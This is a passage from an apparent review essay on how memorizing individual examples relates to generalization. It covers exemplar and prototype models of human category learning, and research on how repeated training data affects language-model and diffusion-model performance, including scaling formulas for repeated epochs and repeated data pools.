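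Hintzman stored patterns of 13 features, together with the names of their categories. Each pattern differed from its prototype in four features. When the cue was only a category's name, the echo resembled the prototype. In one example with nine stored patterns, the echo had the wrong sign on one feature, so it was closer to the prototype than any pattern in memory. The patterns differed from the prototype on different features, so most of the differences canceled out when the patterns were summed. The average correlation between echo and prototype rose from 0.62 with three patterns in a category to 0.79 with nine.

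The simulation also reproduced the forgetting result that had seemed to favor stored prototypes. After Hintzman erased three-quarters of the stored features at random, accuracy fell more for old patterns than for prototypes. Classifying an old pattern depends heavily on one detailed trace, while classifying a prototype depends on several moderately similar traces, which are unlikely to lose the same features.

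In MINERVA 2, exact copies can also improve generalization when each trace is incomplete. If every trace is complete, storing ten copies of each pattern only makes the echo ten times as strong, and the model classifies new patterns as before. But if each trace records only half the features, chosen at random, a single trace misses half the pattern, while ten traces of the same pattern all miss a given feature only about once in 1,000 cases. In every test in Hintzman's simulation of this case, including those on new patterns, ten copies led to better classification than one.

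Posner and Keele found that people who trained on stronger distortions generalized better. Extra practice may explain this, since their participants tended to practice more if their patterns were harder. Hintzman's model MINERVA 2, which stores individual examples, did better after training on mild distortions when it had one copy of each pattern. However, ten copies of medium distortions beat one copy of mild distortions on all the new distorted patterns. Hintzman wanted to show what a memory of this kind could do and did not try to match human scores exactly. The results therefore show that these findings can be explained without stored prototypes, but not that people lack them.

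### The best evidence for prototypes

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that researchers had mostly tested exemplar models on small categories that were hard to tell apart, and only after long training, which are conditions that encourage people to memorize individual items. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, note that at least 30 studies had used the same set of nine items from Medin and Schaffer's paper.

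Smith and Minda followed people from the start of training. In the most informative condition, 16 students learned to sort 14 nonsense words, such as "gafuzi", into two groups. Each group had a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that differed by one letter from the other group's prototype. The students saw every word 40 times and found out after each answer whether it was right. The researchers fitted both kinds of model to each student's answers in successive blocks of 56 trials, and measured error as the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual accuracy.

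Early in training, the prototype model had a smaller error than the exemplar model, 0.47 against 0.56. By the end, the exemplar model's error was much smaller, 0.30 against 0.65. For more than 200 trials, students put the exceptions in the wrong group about as consistently as they put ordinary words in the right one, even though they saw each exception 16 times in that period and received feedback. The exemplar model could not reproduce this pattern. When it matched the students' poor performance on exceptions, it underestimated their accuracy on prototypes by an average of 19 percentage points, and when it matched their accuracy on prototypes, it overestimated their accuracy on exceptions by 44 points.

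In another experiment, Smith and Minda used two groups of four words that were harder to tell apart. The prototype model now had no advantage at any stage, and by the end the exemplar model fit the students' responses much better. The students saw each word 70 times. So people seem to rely on individual examples when a few of them are repeated many times, but this may not hold for larger categories.

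Defenders of exemplar models reply that the tested version was too restrictive because it assumed that people choose each category in proportion to the evidence for it. If people instead nearly always choose the category with more evidence, an exemplar model can predict high accuracy on prototypes and many errors on exceptions. This is a reasonable objection to using model fits as proof of a stored prototype, but the students' slow progress on the exceptions still shows that a learner can see an example many times, with correction, before its identity has much influence on how the learner classifies it.

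Later work suggests that the shift toward exemplars depends partly on the training schedule. In *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024) gave 60 people a similar task in which every word returned once in each block of 14 trials. As before, the exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model grew with time. Another 60 people saw each word often when it was new and less and less often afterward, a pattern earlier researchers had found in newspaper headlines, email and parents' speech. In this second group, the exemplar model's advantage shrank. People may keep details of individual examples available only while those examples are likely to return.

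### Why rare examples may have to be memorized

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) makes a related argument about machine learning. A category such as "bird" contains a few common subtypes and many rare ones, so even in a large training set, many subtypes will appear only once. A learner cannot average over a single example or find a pattern in it. If other subtypes offer no guidance, the learner can classify the next member correctly only by remembering the label of the one it has seen.

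Each rare subtype contributes little to overall accuracy, but together they can matter a great deal. Feldman's lower bound on the cost of failing to memorize them has roughly this form:

added error ≥ τ × number of single examples that the learner gets wrong

Here τ is the expected share of future cases that belong to a subtype that appeared once in training. In a made-up example, 10,000 subtypes appear once each, and each accounts for 1 in 100,000 future cases on average. Together they make up 10% of future cases, so a learner that ignores them all could lose up to 10 percentage points of accuracy.

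By the same argument, an accurate learner may memorize useless examples, because a single example is often not enough to distinguish a rare subtype from a mislabeled picture or an oddity that will never recur. If rare subtypes together make up enough of the data, the best policy is to memorize every isolated example. If most isolated examples are errors, or if rare subtypes make up little of the data, memorizing them gains little.

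Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They used thousands of networks to measure the counterfactual memorization of each training image and, in the same way, its effect on accuracy for each test image. In CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 categories, they found 964 that networks had memorized and that clearly improved accuracy on at least one test image. Removing these 964 lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, as much as removing 11,000 photographs at random. Most of the test images that benefited depended on a single training image, as Feldman's argument predicts.

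Part of this gain comes from overlap between the training and test sets, because some of the matched photographs are near-duplicates. In those pairs, memorizing the training image helps the model classify an almost identical test image, which is a weaker result than helping it recognize a different bird of the same rare kind.

In 2025, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu showed that the need to memorize can decline as the amount of data increases. They analyzed several simple classification problems in which each example consists of d numbers. With only a handful of examples, an accurate learner must retain an amount of information about its training data proportional to d. This requirement falls as the number of examples grows, at a rate that depends on the problem. The examples in these proofs are independent, so exact copies would not reduce the requirement in the same way, because a learner needs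 several different members of a subtype to find out what they have in common.

Stored examples can also mislead when similar cases need different answers, as they misled Wei and colleagues' models on the paired WinoGrande questions. An exemplar model would make the same mistake, for the same reason that Medin and Schaffer expected 0000 to be harder than 1111.

Whether an example is isolated may also depend on the model. Kazdan and colleagues found in 2026 that stronger language models treat a page and its translation as more alike than weaker models do. A document with no close matches in the training data for a weaker model may therefore have several for a stronger one, which would have less need to memorize it.

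## How many copies, of how large a set, do harm

A developer with only a billion tokens in a rare language may train on all of them many times because there is nothing else to use. Four passes over a whole training set are almost as good as the same amount of new text. A developer with plenty of text may instead repeat a small part of it, such as an encyclopedia, far more often than the rest. Repeating a small part a hundred times or more can waste a third of the training computation, even when nine-tenths of the text processed is new.

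### Repeating the whole training set

The usual estimate of what a repeated token is worth comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts the held-out loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens without repeats:

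loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training set grows.

To allow for repeats, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful, D′. They assumed that each pass over the data is worth a fixed percentage less than the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

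D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Fitting the formula to 182 of their runs gave R* = 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the last.

| Epochs | R | Value in passes over fresh text | Share of the value of fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−0.195)) = 3.73 | 93% |
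| 40 | 39 | 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−2.534)) = 15.17 | 38% |

By this formula, the 40th pass is worth about 8% of a fresh one, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 fresh ones. The effect on the loss is smaller than the table suggests, because β is only about 0.35. The third term of the loss is 2.5% larger after four epochs than with fresh text, and 41% larger after 40 epochs.

The result for four epochs agrees well with direct measurements. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. Their scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly.

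The figure for 40 epochs is probably too optimistic. The formula allows extra passes to become worthless but not harmful, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which more epochs had clearly made the model worse. They acknowledge that the formula greatly underestimates the final loss of some models, including ones trained for 44 epochs, whose loss began to rise partway through training. R* also depends on the formula's discount for parameters beyond the number that suits the amount of data. When they removed that discount, the formula fit only slightly less well, but R* fell to 2.92. With that value, 40 epochs would be worth less than one pass over four times as much fresh text.

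### When another epoch makes the model worse

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a formula in which repetition can do harm:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and the fourth adds a penalty for overfitting. Each extra pass lowers the third term by less than the pass before, but increases the penalty by the same amount. Eventually another pass adds more to the penalty than it takes off the third term, and the loss rises. Because the penalty is proportional to N/U, the number of parameters per distinct token, this happens after fewer passes for larger models and smaller datasets. In a more detailed version of the formula, with four fitted constants in the penalty instead of one, each pass adds more to the penalty than the last.

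Lovelace and colleagues fitted these formulas to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. Even the simple version described Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than the original formula did. Lovelace and colleagues also used each formula to calculate the best model size and number of epochs for 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, then trained a model with those settings to test the result.

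| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting extra computation into more epochs rather than a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants A, B, E, α and β, which Muennighoff's team had taken from another group's training runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted these constants to the Muennighoff team's own single-epoch runs, the discount for surplus parameters almost disappeared.

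How soon repetition becomes harmful also depends on the training settings, especially weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, which lowered P by about 70%. The increase also raised the loss after a single epoch, so stronger weight decay is worthwhile only when the data repeats enough.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues had already found, in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), that the best weight decay for large models on little data was about 30 times the usual value. They used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the weight decay for each size, larger models did better throughout the range they tested, and 8 to 16 epochs worked best.

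Kim and colleagues also found that overfitting can be less harmful in a group of models than in one. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further, and large groups did best when each model was trained for more epochs, and with less weight decay, than is optimal for a model used alone. They suggest that each overfitted model may learn different features of the data.

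In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) increased the number of useful epochs by changing other training settings. With 1 billion distinct tokens and batches of 512 sequences, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did best after 8 epochs, with a held-out loss of 3.12. With batches of 64, it did best after 20 epochs, and the loss fell to 2.98. Smaller batches give a noisier estimate of how to change the parameters, which probably makes it harder for a model to fit the peculiarities of individual documents. Joining the documents into new sequences in every epoch and applying weight decay to the numbers that represent each token moved the best point to 32 epochs and the loss to 2.95. For a model with 153 million parameters, the same series of changes moved the best point from 40 epochs to 112 and then to 240.

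The loss was lowest at these points, but that doesn't mean 240 passes over a billion tokens are as good as 240 billion new ones. Small batches also make training slow, because a developer can't spread the work over as many chips. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens, could take more than 20 years to reach its lowest loss.

### Waiting until the model forgets

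In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suggest choosing when to repeat text by measuring how quickly a model forgets it. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on web text without repeats and saved checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint, they compared the model's loss on text it had seen a certain number of tokens earlier with its loss on text it had never seen. The loss was lower on the text it had seen, but this difference had mostly faded after another 1 to 5 billion tokens, whether the model had trained on 20 billion tokens so far or 500 billion. They call this interval the memorization window. It measures how long training on a text continues to lower the model's loss on it, not whether the model can recite it.

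If a text is repeated before the window has passed, the model still retains much of it, so it learns less from the repeat and is more likely to overfit. Zuo and colleagues tested this by mixing 0.8 billion tokens of worked mathematics problems with different amounts of web text to vary the gap between repeats. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked at about 30 epochs when the gap was 0.85 billion tokens, at about 125 epochs when it was 0.95 billion, and at about 175 epochs when it was 1.6 billion. Increasing the gap to 3.2 billion tokens brought no further benefit.

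The longer gap cannot be the only reason for these results. Adding 0.05 billion tokens of web text to the mathematics greatly improved accuracy but made the gap only 6% longer. The web text probably helped by making the training data more varied. Zuo and colleagues have not yet built a system that schedules repeats automatically, and they tested only one small model on one subject. They do agree with Min that small models can benefit from far more than four epochs.

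### Repeating a small part of the training set

When only part of the data repeats, the damage depends heavily on how concentrated the repeats are. Hernandez and colleagues drew 10% of training tokens from a repeated pool and kept the rest unique. They found that a mid-sized pool did more damage than either a larger pool shown fewer times or a smaller pool shown more times. In one such case, a model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times had a held-out loss nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters trained without repeats.

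The damage was greatest at about the point where the loss on the pool approached zero, meaning that the model had memorized it. Hernandez and colleagues explain this with some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has a loss of 2.2. Suppose that the larger model memorizes the pool completely, but that this leaves it no better than the smaller model on everything else. Its average training loss is then

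0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly lower than 2.0, so training can favor memorizing the pool even if doing so halves the model's effective size. A very large pool is too much for the model to memorize, and a tiny one takes up little of its capacity. The arithmetic shows that giving up effective size to memorize the pool would lower the training loss, but not that this happens inside the network.

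Hernandez and colleagues also looked for damage to language models' ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, even one they never saw in training. Models do this partly with induction heads, circuits made of two attention units. If a text has mentioned "Dursley" and the model has just read "Durs" again, the circuit finds the earlier "Durs" and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. This works for any name, so it is a form of generalization.

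To test copying, the researchers gave models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row and measured the loss. When 3% of training tokens came from a pool at the most damaging repeat count, some models did only as well on this test as models a third of their size. On ordinary held-out text, the same amount of repetition made models perform like ones at most 15% smaller. The researchers also measured how strongly attention heads focused on the right earlier token in sequences of random tokens. By this measure of induction heads, the models had lost about a third of their effective size.

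The effect is visible in single words. In "unDursleyish", a small two-layer model trained without repeats gave "ley" a 68% probability after "Durs", while one trained with repeats gave it 0.4%. The second model did slightly better on a few other names. The researchers could not determine whether the induction heads had weakened or other parts of the network were interfering with them, so the evidence shows only a correlation between memorizing the pool and losing these circuits.

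### The most damaging repeat count

Because Hernandez and colleagues used the same training budget for every model, small models had far more data per parameter than large ones. Chudnovsky and colleagues removed this imbalance by setting the budget at 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also tried budgets from a quarter to four times that amount. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web pages. One-tenth of the tokens always came from a repeated pool, and only the size of the pool and the repeat count changed.

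For the largest model, the quantities are:

training budget = 20 × 344 million = 6.88 billion tokens

repeated tokens = 10% of 6.88 billion = 688 million

pool size = 688 million / repeat count

The repeated data totaled 688 million tokens, so the pool could be 68.8 million tokens shown 10 times or 688,000 tokens shown 1,000 times. Held-out loss was highest when a pool of about 4.4 million tokens (the paper rounds this to 4.5 million) was shown about 155 times. The smallest model did worst when 50,000 tokens were shown about 1,400 times. Across all sizes and budgets, the worst repeat count raised the loss by 1.0 to 4.2% compared with no repetition.

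Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. From their models without repeats, Chudnovsky and colleagues estimated how loss depends on C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

loss = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ / C^0.317

At the worst repeat count, the largest model's loss was about 0.65 above the floor of 2.365. By this formula, a model trained without repeats would reach the same loss with 67% as much computation. Using all of the computation would multiply the part above the floor by 0.67^0.317, or 0.88, reducing it to about 0.57. The repeats therefore raised the loss by about 0.08, which is less than 3% of the total loss but equivalent to losing a third of the computation. The equivalent loss of computation was 19% for the two smallest models, 21% for the next two and 26% for the model with 153 million parameters.

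This harm is much greater than it would be if the repeated tokens just taught the model nothing new. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, a pool of 4.4 million tokens is never worth more than 16.4 times its size, or about 73 million fresh tokens. Adding the 6.19 billion unique tokens gives 6.26 billion, only 9% below the full budget. Most of the harm must therefore come from the copies making the model worse at predicting other text, an effect that a formula based on repeating the whole dataset cannot predict.

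The estimates have some weaknesses. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained one model for each combination of settings and based the conversion to computation on only six models. The peaks were broad, and at very high repeat counts the loss often recovered only partly. Chudnovsky and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay greatly reduces the harm from repeating a whole dataset. It might do the same for a repeated pool, but Chudnovsky and colleagues did not vary it.

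### How far the trend extends

Larger models did worst at lower repeat counts. Chudnovsky and colleagues summarize the trend as

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ / N^0.96

This means that doubling a model's parameters roughly halves the repeat count at which it does worst. For 344 million parameters the formula gives 147 repeats, close to the measured 155. For 7 billion it gives about 8. Above about 62 billion it gives less than one, which is impossible because a model has to be trained on a text at least once.

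The trend must therefore break down somewhere, and the experiments cover only a tenfold range of model sizes. As models grow, the most damaging pool becomes a larger share of the training set, because it grows with about N^1.84 while the training budget grows only with N. Eventually it would fill the entire tenth of the data reserved for repeats. (The paper's abstract describes the most damaging amount of repeated data as growing faster than computation, but the fitted exponent is 0.93, so it grows slightly more slowly.)

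The formula also gives only the location of the peak, so a developer cannot use it to work out how much damage 8 repeats would do to a model with 7 billion parameters. Hernandez and colleagues made a similar extrapolation and predicted that showing data just twice would noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But they assumed that such models would train on only 100 billion tokens, and expected less damage with the longer training that large models usually receive.

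The same concentration of copies does not harm every kind of learning. Heavily repeated pools of examples helped Charton and Kempe's models on arithmetic tasks. The repeated share of the data also matters. The texts that Wei and colleagues inserted made up less than a thousandth of the tokens and did not reduce general performance.

### Why a tiny pool does less harm than a middling one

To show that the peak is not peculiar to language models, Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced it in linear regression, where they could calculate the expected error exactly. The setup has four parts:

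1. Each example is a list of random numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of all of them.
2. The learner sees only the first m numbers in each list. The hidden numbers still affect the label, so each label contains an offset that the learner cannot explain.
3. The training set has n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each.
4. The learner chooses the weights that give the smallest total squared error on the training set.

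With new examples, the offsets differ and largely cancel out. All copies of one example have the same offset, so the learner mistakes a single accident for a pattern that it has observed r times. In the paper's notation, the expected error on new examples is proportional to

1 + tr[(C_u + rC_d)⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) (C_u + rC_d)⁻¹]

The matrices C_u and C_d describe how strongly the unique and the repeated examples influence each direction in the space of inputs, and tr adds up the error over all directions. The 1 is the unavoidable error from the hidden numbers. The outer factors contain r because r copies count as r examples when the learner sets its weights. The middle factor contains r² because the copies' identical offsets add up instead of canceling. If the copies were r different examples, it would contain r instead of r².

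A simplified case shows where the peak comes from. Suppose that the learner sees 100 numbers per example, that 900 examples appear once, and that repeats fill another 100 places in the training set. Assume also that the unique examples cover all 100 directions evenly and that each repeated example affects one direction of its own. A direction without a repeated example then adds 1/900, or 0.0011, to the error. A direction with one adds

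(900 + 100r²) / (900 + 100r)²

| Repeated pool | Times shown | Added error per affected direction | Added error over all 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.100 |
| 10 examples | 10 | 0.0030 | 0.130 |
| 1 example | 100 | 0.0084 | 0.118 |

If the learner trained on the 900 unique examples alone, the total would be 0.111. So adding 100 new examples helps, while adding either repeated pool is worse than adding nothing. The single example shown 100 times does the most damage in its own direction, but once the learner fits it almost perfectly, more copies change very little, and the added error in that direction can never exceed 0.01. The other 99 directions are unaffected. The pool of 10 does less damage in each direction it affects, but it affects ten times as many.

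In this explanation, the copies do harm because they give too much weight to the accidental features of a few examples. It doesn't depend on Hernandez and colleagues' proposal that memorization uses up a model's capacity. But the regression has nothing comparable to induction heads, so it cannot explain why the ability to continue patterns suffered most.

It also explains why a peak exists better than where it falls. In the simplified case, the worst repeat count rises roughly in proportion to n/m, the number of unique examples for each number the learner sees. The closest equivalent in a language model is training tokens per parameter. When Chudnovsky and colleagues held this ratio constant, the worst repeat count still fell from about 1,400 in the smallest model to 155 in the largest. When they changed the ratio, it stayed about the same. They present the regression as an illustration of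 one way repetition can do harm, not as a quantitative model of language model training.

### Copying in image generators

The number of distinct examples also affects copying in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained such models on subsets of four image collections and compared each generated image with the most similar training image. As the number of training images grew, the share of generated images that were copies fell and the share of new ones rose. Networks with more parameters kept copying at larger set sizes. Near the transition from copying to generating new images, the models also repeatedly produced some images that matched no training image.

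Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, treats the training of diffusion models as a race between memorization and generalization. A larger set should delay memorization because each image returns less often. With batches of 100, each image appears once every 10 updates in a set of 1,000, but once every 100 updates in a set of 10,000. If copying starts after a fixed number of appearances per image, it will start after ten times as many updates with the larger set, which leaves the network more time to learn what the images have in common. Pham's results are consistent with this, although they compare sets of different sizes and do not measure when copying begins.

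## Whether remembering examples costs generalization

Hernandez and colleagues proposed that memorizing a repeated pool leaves a language model with less capacity for everything else. Some psychologists suspect a similar tradeoff in people, because attending to what makes each example different could weaken a learner's grasp of what the examples share. If either idea is right, training that improves memory for examples should lower accuracy on new ones.

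### Fifteen patterns or three hundred

The most direct test in people is the dot-pattern study by Homa and colleagues. In its first experiment, 58 students learned three categories, practicing either 15 patterns 20 times each or 300 patterns once each. Learning was no slower without repeats, contrary to what Homa and colleagues expected. The students who never saw a pattern twice were slightly ahead for the first 6 rounds of 15 patterns. The students who saw repeats were generally ahead in the last 12, probably because they had begun to memorize their small set.

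On the transfer test, accuracy fell as the new patterns became more distorted, and it fell faster for the students who had practiced with repeats. The students without repeats did better on medium distortions, the kind both groups had practiced, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The groups did not differ significantly on prototypes or on mild or strong distortions. One borderline result among four comparisons is weak evidence that repetition harmed generalization.

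Two further experiments tested recognition after 15 rounds of practice. In the larger one, 127 students judged whether they had seen each pattern before. Some patterns were old, some were new but from the same categories, and some were from unfamiliar categories. Only students who had practiced with repeats could tell old patterns from new ones in the same categories. Both groups rejected most patterns from unfamiliar categories, calling only 15% (with repeats) and 19% (without repeats) of them old. The students without repeats had therefore learned the categories, even though they could not pick out the patterns they had seen.

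These students might have used "old" to mean "from a familiar category", so the last experiment left out the unrelated patterns. The result was the same. The recognition score d′ was 1.09 with repeats and −0.04 without them.

Different students took the classification and recognition tests, so the study cannot show whether individuals who remembered more generalized less.

### What the students had stored

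Homa and colleagues considered these results a serious problem for exemplar models, which predict faster learning with repeats. The recognition results also seemed to count against these models. Students without repeats were no more likely to recognize a pattern from the last round of practice than one from the first, yet they called 92% of the prototypes old without having seen any of them.

Exemplar theorists had faced a similar problem with amnesic patients, who classified dot patterns well despite poor recognition. In 1998, Nosofsky and Zaki replied that the patients still had enough memory to classify the patterns. The patients got about 65% of recognition judgments right (guessing would give 50%), and an exemplar model with equally weak memory could still classify. But one patient, E.P., classified almost normally even though E.P.'s recognition was no better than chance, and Nosofsky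 and Zaki acknowledged that their basic model could not fit this case. Homa and colleagues argue that the students they tested were like E.P.

They suggest instead that the students formed a prototype early and kept adjusting it, since memorizing patterns that never return is pointless. To test this, they fitted two models to the results for learning, classification and recognition. One model assumed that every student stored patterns, while the mixed model assumed that students who saw repeated patterns stored them and the rest used a prototype. Both had eight adjustable numbers, and the mixed model had the smaller typical error, 0.028 against 0.048. But part of its success comes from its assumptions, because a student who remembers only a prototype cannot tell an old medium distortion from a new one.

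Hu and Nosofsky replied with simulations in which an exemplar model reproduced the combination of good classification and failed recognition. A pattern's familiarity is its total similarity to everything in memory, and a rough calculation of it shows how this can happen. The table assumes 15 rounds of practice. It uses the distances and steepness (c = 2) from the earlier three-category example, plus Homa and colleagues' figure of 0.45 for the distance between a prototype and a medium distortion.

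| Test pattern | Familiarity after 15 patterns, 15 times each | Familiarity after 225 patterns, once each |
|---|---|---|
| Old pattern | 35.3 | 24.6 |
| New pattern from the same category | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Prototype | 36.6 | 36.6 |

An old pattern is 48% more familiar than a new one with repeats, but only 3% more familiar without them, because one exact match adds little to 224 partial ones. A learner could therefore store every pattern and still be unable to tell old from new. The prototype is more familiar than any old pattern because it is fairly close to every member of its category.

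The calculation gives new patterns the same familiarity in both groups, so it does not explain why students with repeats mistook fewer new patterns for old ones (62%, against 78% for the others). These students may have set a higher standard for calling a pattern old, or repetition may have made their memories more precise. When Homa and colleagues fitted the exemplar model, similarity fell more steeply with distance for students with repeats (c was 2.93, against 1.94 for the others).

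Hu and Nosofsky reran the comparison with new participants, who learned substantially faster when examples were repeated, as exemplar models predict. Gorman (2024), in *Combined Experiments*, lists test results for 89 students who practiced for 225 trials, seeing either 15 patterns 15 times each or a different pattern on every trial.

| Test patterns | Accuracy with repeats | Accuracy without repeats |
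|---|---|---|
| Practiced patterns | 91% | 84% |
| Prototypes | 91% | 91% |
| New mild distortions | 88% | 86% |
| New medium distortions | 82% | 82% |
| New strong distortions | 73% | 72% |

Repetition improved accuracy on the practiced patterns by 7 percentage points without measurably reducing accuracy on new ones. Students also learned no more about the categories from practicing with 225 different patterns than from practicing with 15.

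It is still unclear why repeats sped up learning in one laboratory and not in the other. Recognition results also do not settle what people store when patterns never repeat, because exemplar and prototype models can both explain why people classify well but fail to recognize old patterns. Homa and colleagues named Hintzman's MINERVA 2 as a possible exception to their argument, since it stores only individual traces but can assemble something like a prototype from them, though they doubted that enough detail would survive for this to work.

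A follow-up by Homa and Blair, *Category Generalization After Entrenched Versus Probabilistic Erroneous Feedback*, suggests that repetition may do more harm when some of the feedback is wrong. Students who saw the same patterns in every round learned the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Those who saw new patterns each round gave the wrong labels less and less often, presumably because they were judging by the category as a whole, and they later classified new patterns somewhat better than the other group. A prototype model best described the students who saw new patterns but could not account for those who saw repeats, which again favors the mixed view.

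### The number of examples and how typical they are

Practice without repeats gives people more distinct examples, but which examples they see may matter more than how many. In *Training Set Coherence and Set Size Effects on Concept Generalization and Recognition*, Bowman and Zeithamova (2020) separately varied the size of a training set and its coherence, meaning how similar the examples were to the category average. Participants then classified new examples at various distances from that average.

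People generalized better after training on coherent sets, even to new examples far from the average. The size of the set had little effect. The benefit of coherence agrees with Hu and Nosofsky's 2024 finding that people learn better from mild distortions than from strong ones when the amount of practice is equal.

Coherence also affected how people seemed to classify. In the first experiment, fewer people relied on a prototype after training on less coherent sets, unless the training was longer. In the second, nearly half of the people trained on less coherent sets scored at chance, and neither an exemplar model nor a prototype model clearly described their answers. They had apparently learned little about either the examples or the concept, rather than memorizing the examples at the expense of the concept.

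A larger number of distinct examples helped in *Exemplar Variance Supports Robust Learning of Facial Identity*, where people learned to recognize individuals from photographs. One group saw six new photographs of each individual on every trial, and the other saw the same six every time. Those who saw new photographs were later better at telling whether a cropped, grayscale face belonged to someone they had studied.

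Photographs of one face can differ in lighting, angle and expression, and six cannot cover all of this variation. The people who saw repeats may therefore have done worse only because they saw fewer different photographs, not because their memory of the six interfered. The dot patterns varied only in the positions of nine dots, so a few examples may have been enough to represent each category.

### Specific and general memory in the same people

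If remembering details interferes with learning a concept, people who try to remember details should learn the concept poorly. Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024), in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, tested this with cartoon animals that varied in eight features, such as color, feet and tail. In the first experiment, 71 students had to remember which background scene went with each of eight animals, and saw each pair 25 times. Four of the scenes were forests and four were mountains, and the animals in each habitat were variations on one prototype. The researchers did not mention these categories.

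Most of the eight animals differed from one another in four features, whether or not they shared a habitat, so appearance alone did not reveal the categories. After a test on the pairs, the students guessed whether new animals lived in forests or mountains. They did about as well as people who had learned to sort the same animals with feedback. In both groups, most people's answers fitted a prototype model, though somewhat more of those who had memorized pairs relied on particular animals. Houser and colleagues found only partial evidence that people who had formed a general concept remembered fewer of the specific pairs.

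In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) scanned the brains of 29 people who studied similar cartoon animals labeled as two species and took a test after each of four rounds of study. Across the four tests, accuracy was 83% for studied animals and 77% for new animals equally far from the prototypes. Accuracy on new animals rose over time while the advantage for studied animals stayed about the same, so learning the species did not noticeably reduce the influence of particular animals during this period.

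The brain scans also suggested that people held both kinds of knowledge at once. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus matched the predictions of a prototype model, while activity in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes matched those of an exemplar model. By the final, longer test, only the prototype pattern remained, and the advantage for studied animals was no longer significant. Memory for the individual animals may have faded, or people may have stopped using it once they knew the species well.

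Researchers can also look for a trade-off by comparing people. In *Individual Differences in Memory Generalization*, Frank, Ashby and Zeithamova (2021) correlated people's scores on a range of memory tasks. Six measures of specific memory, including recognition of faces and recall of word pairs, all correlated positively with one another, by 0.10 to 0.47. One measure of generalization was how often people who had studied related words, such as "bed" and "rest", falsely remembered another, such as "sleep". People who recalled more of the studied words made fewer of these errors (a correlation of −0.37).

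A trade-off would produce that correlation, but someone who remembers the list well also has better grounds for rejecting a word that was not on it. Comparisons across people can also hide a trade-off, because people who concentrate harder may do better on both kinds of task.

*Conceptual relatedness promotes memory generalization at the cost of detailed recollection* avoids this problem by testing the same people on different materials. Participants learned, for example, that a pencil and a pair of scissors both went with one scene, and that the pencil also went with a second scene. The experiment tested whether they would infer that the scissors went with the second scene too. Half of the object pairs came from the same category, like the pencil and scissors, and half came from different categories, like a watch and a fork.

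People made more of these inferences when the objects were related, but they remembered the details less well. This is the clearest human evidence of a trade-off, but it does not show that strengthening memory for details would weaken generalization.

### Memorization at the point of best learning

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether language models have already begun to memorize when they generalize best. They used 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on artificial languages with known grammars. They measured memorization with their strict criterion, contextual memorization, which they illustrate with an English speaker and a German speaker reciting the same German paragraph. The German speaker relies less on memorization because they can work out much of the text from knowing the language.

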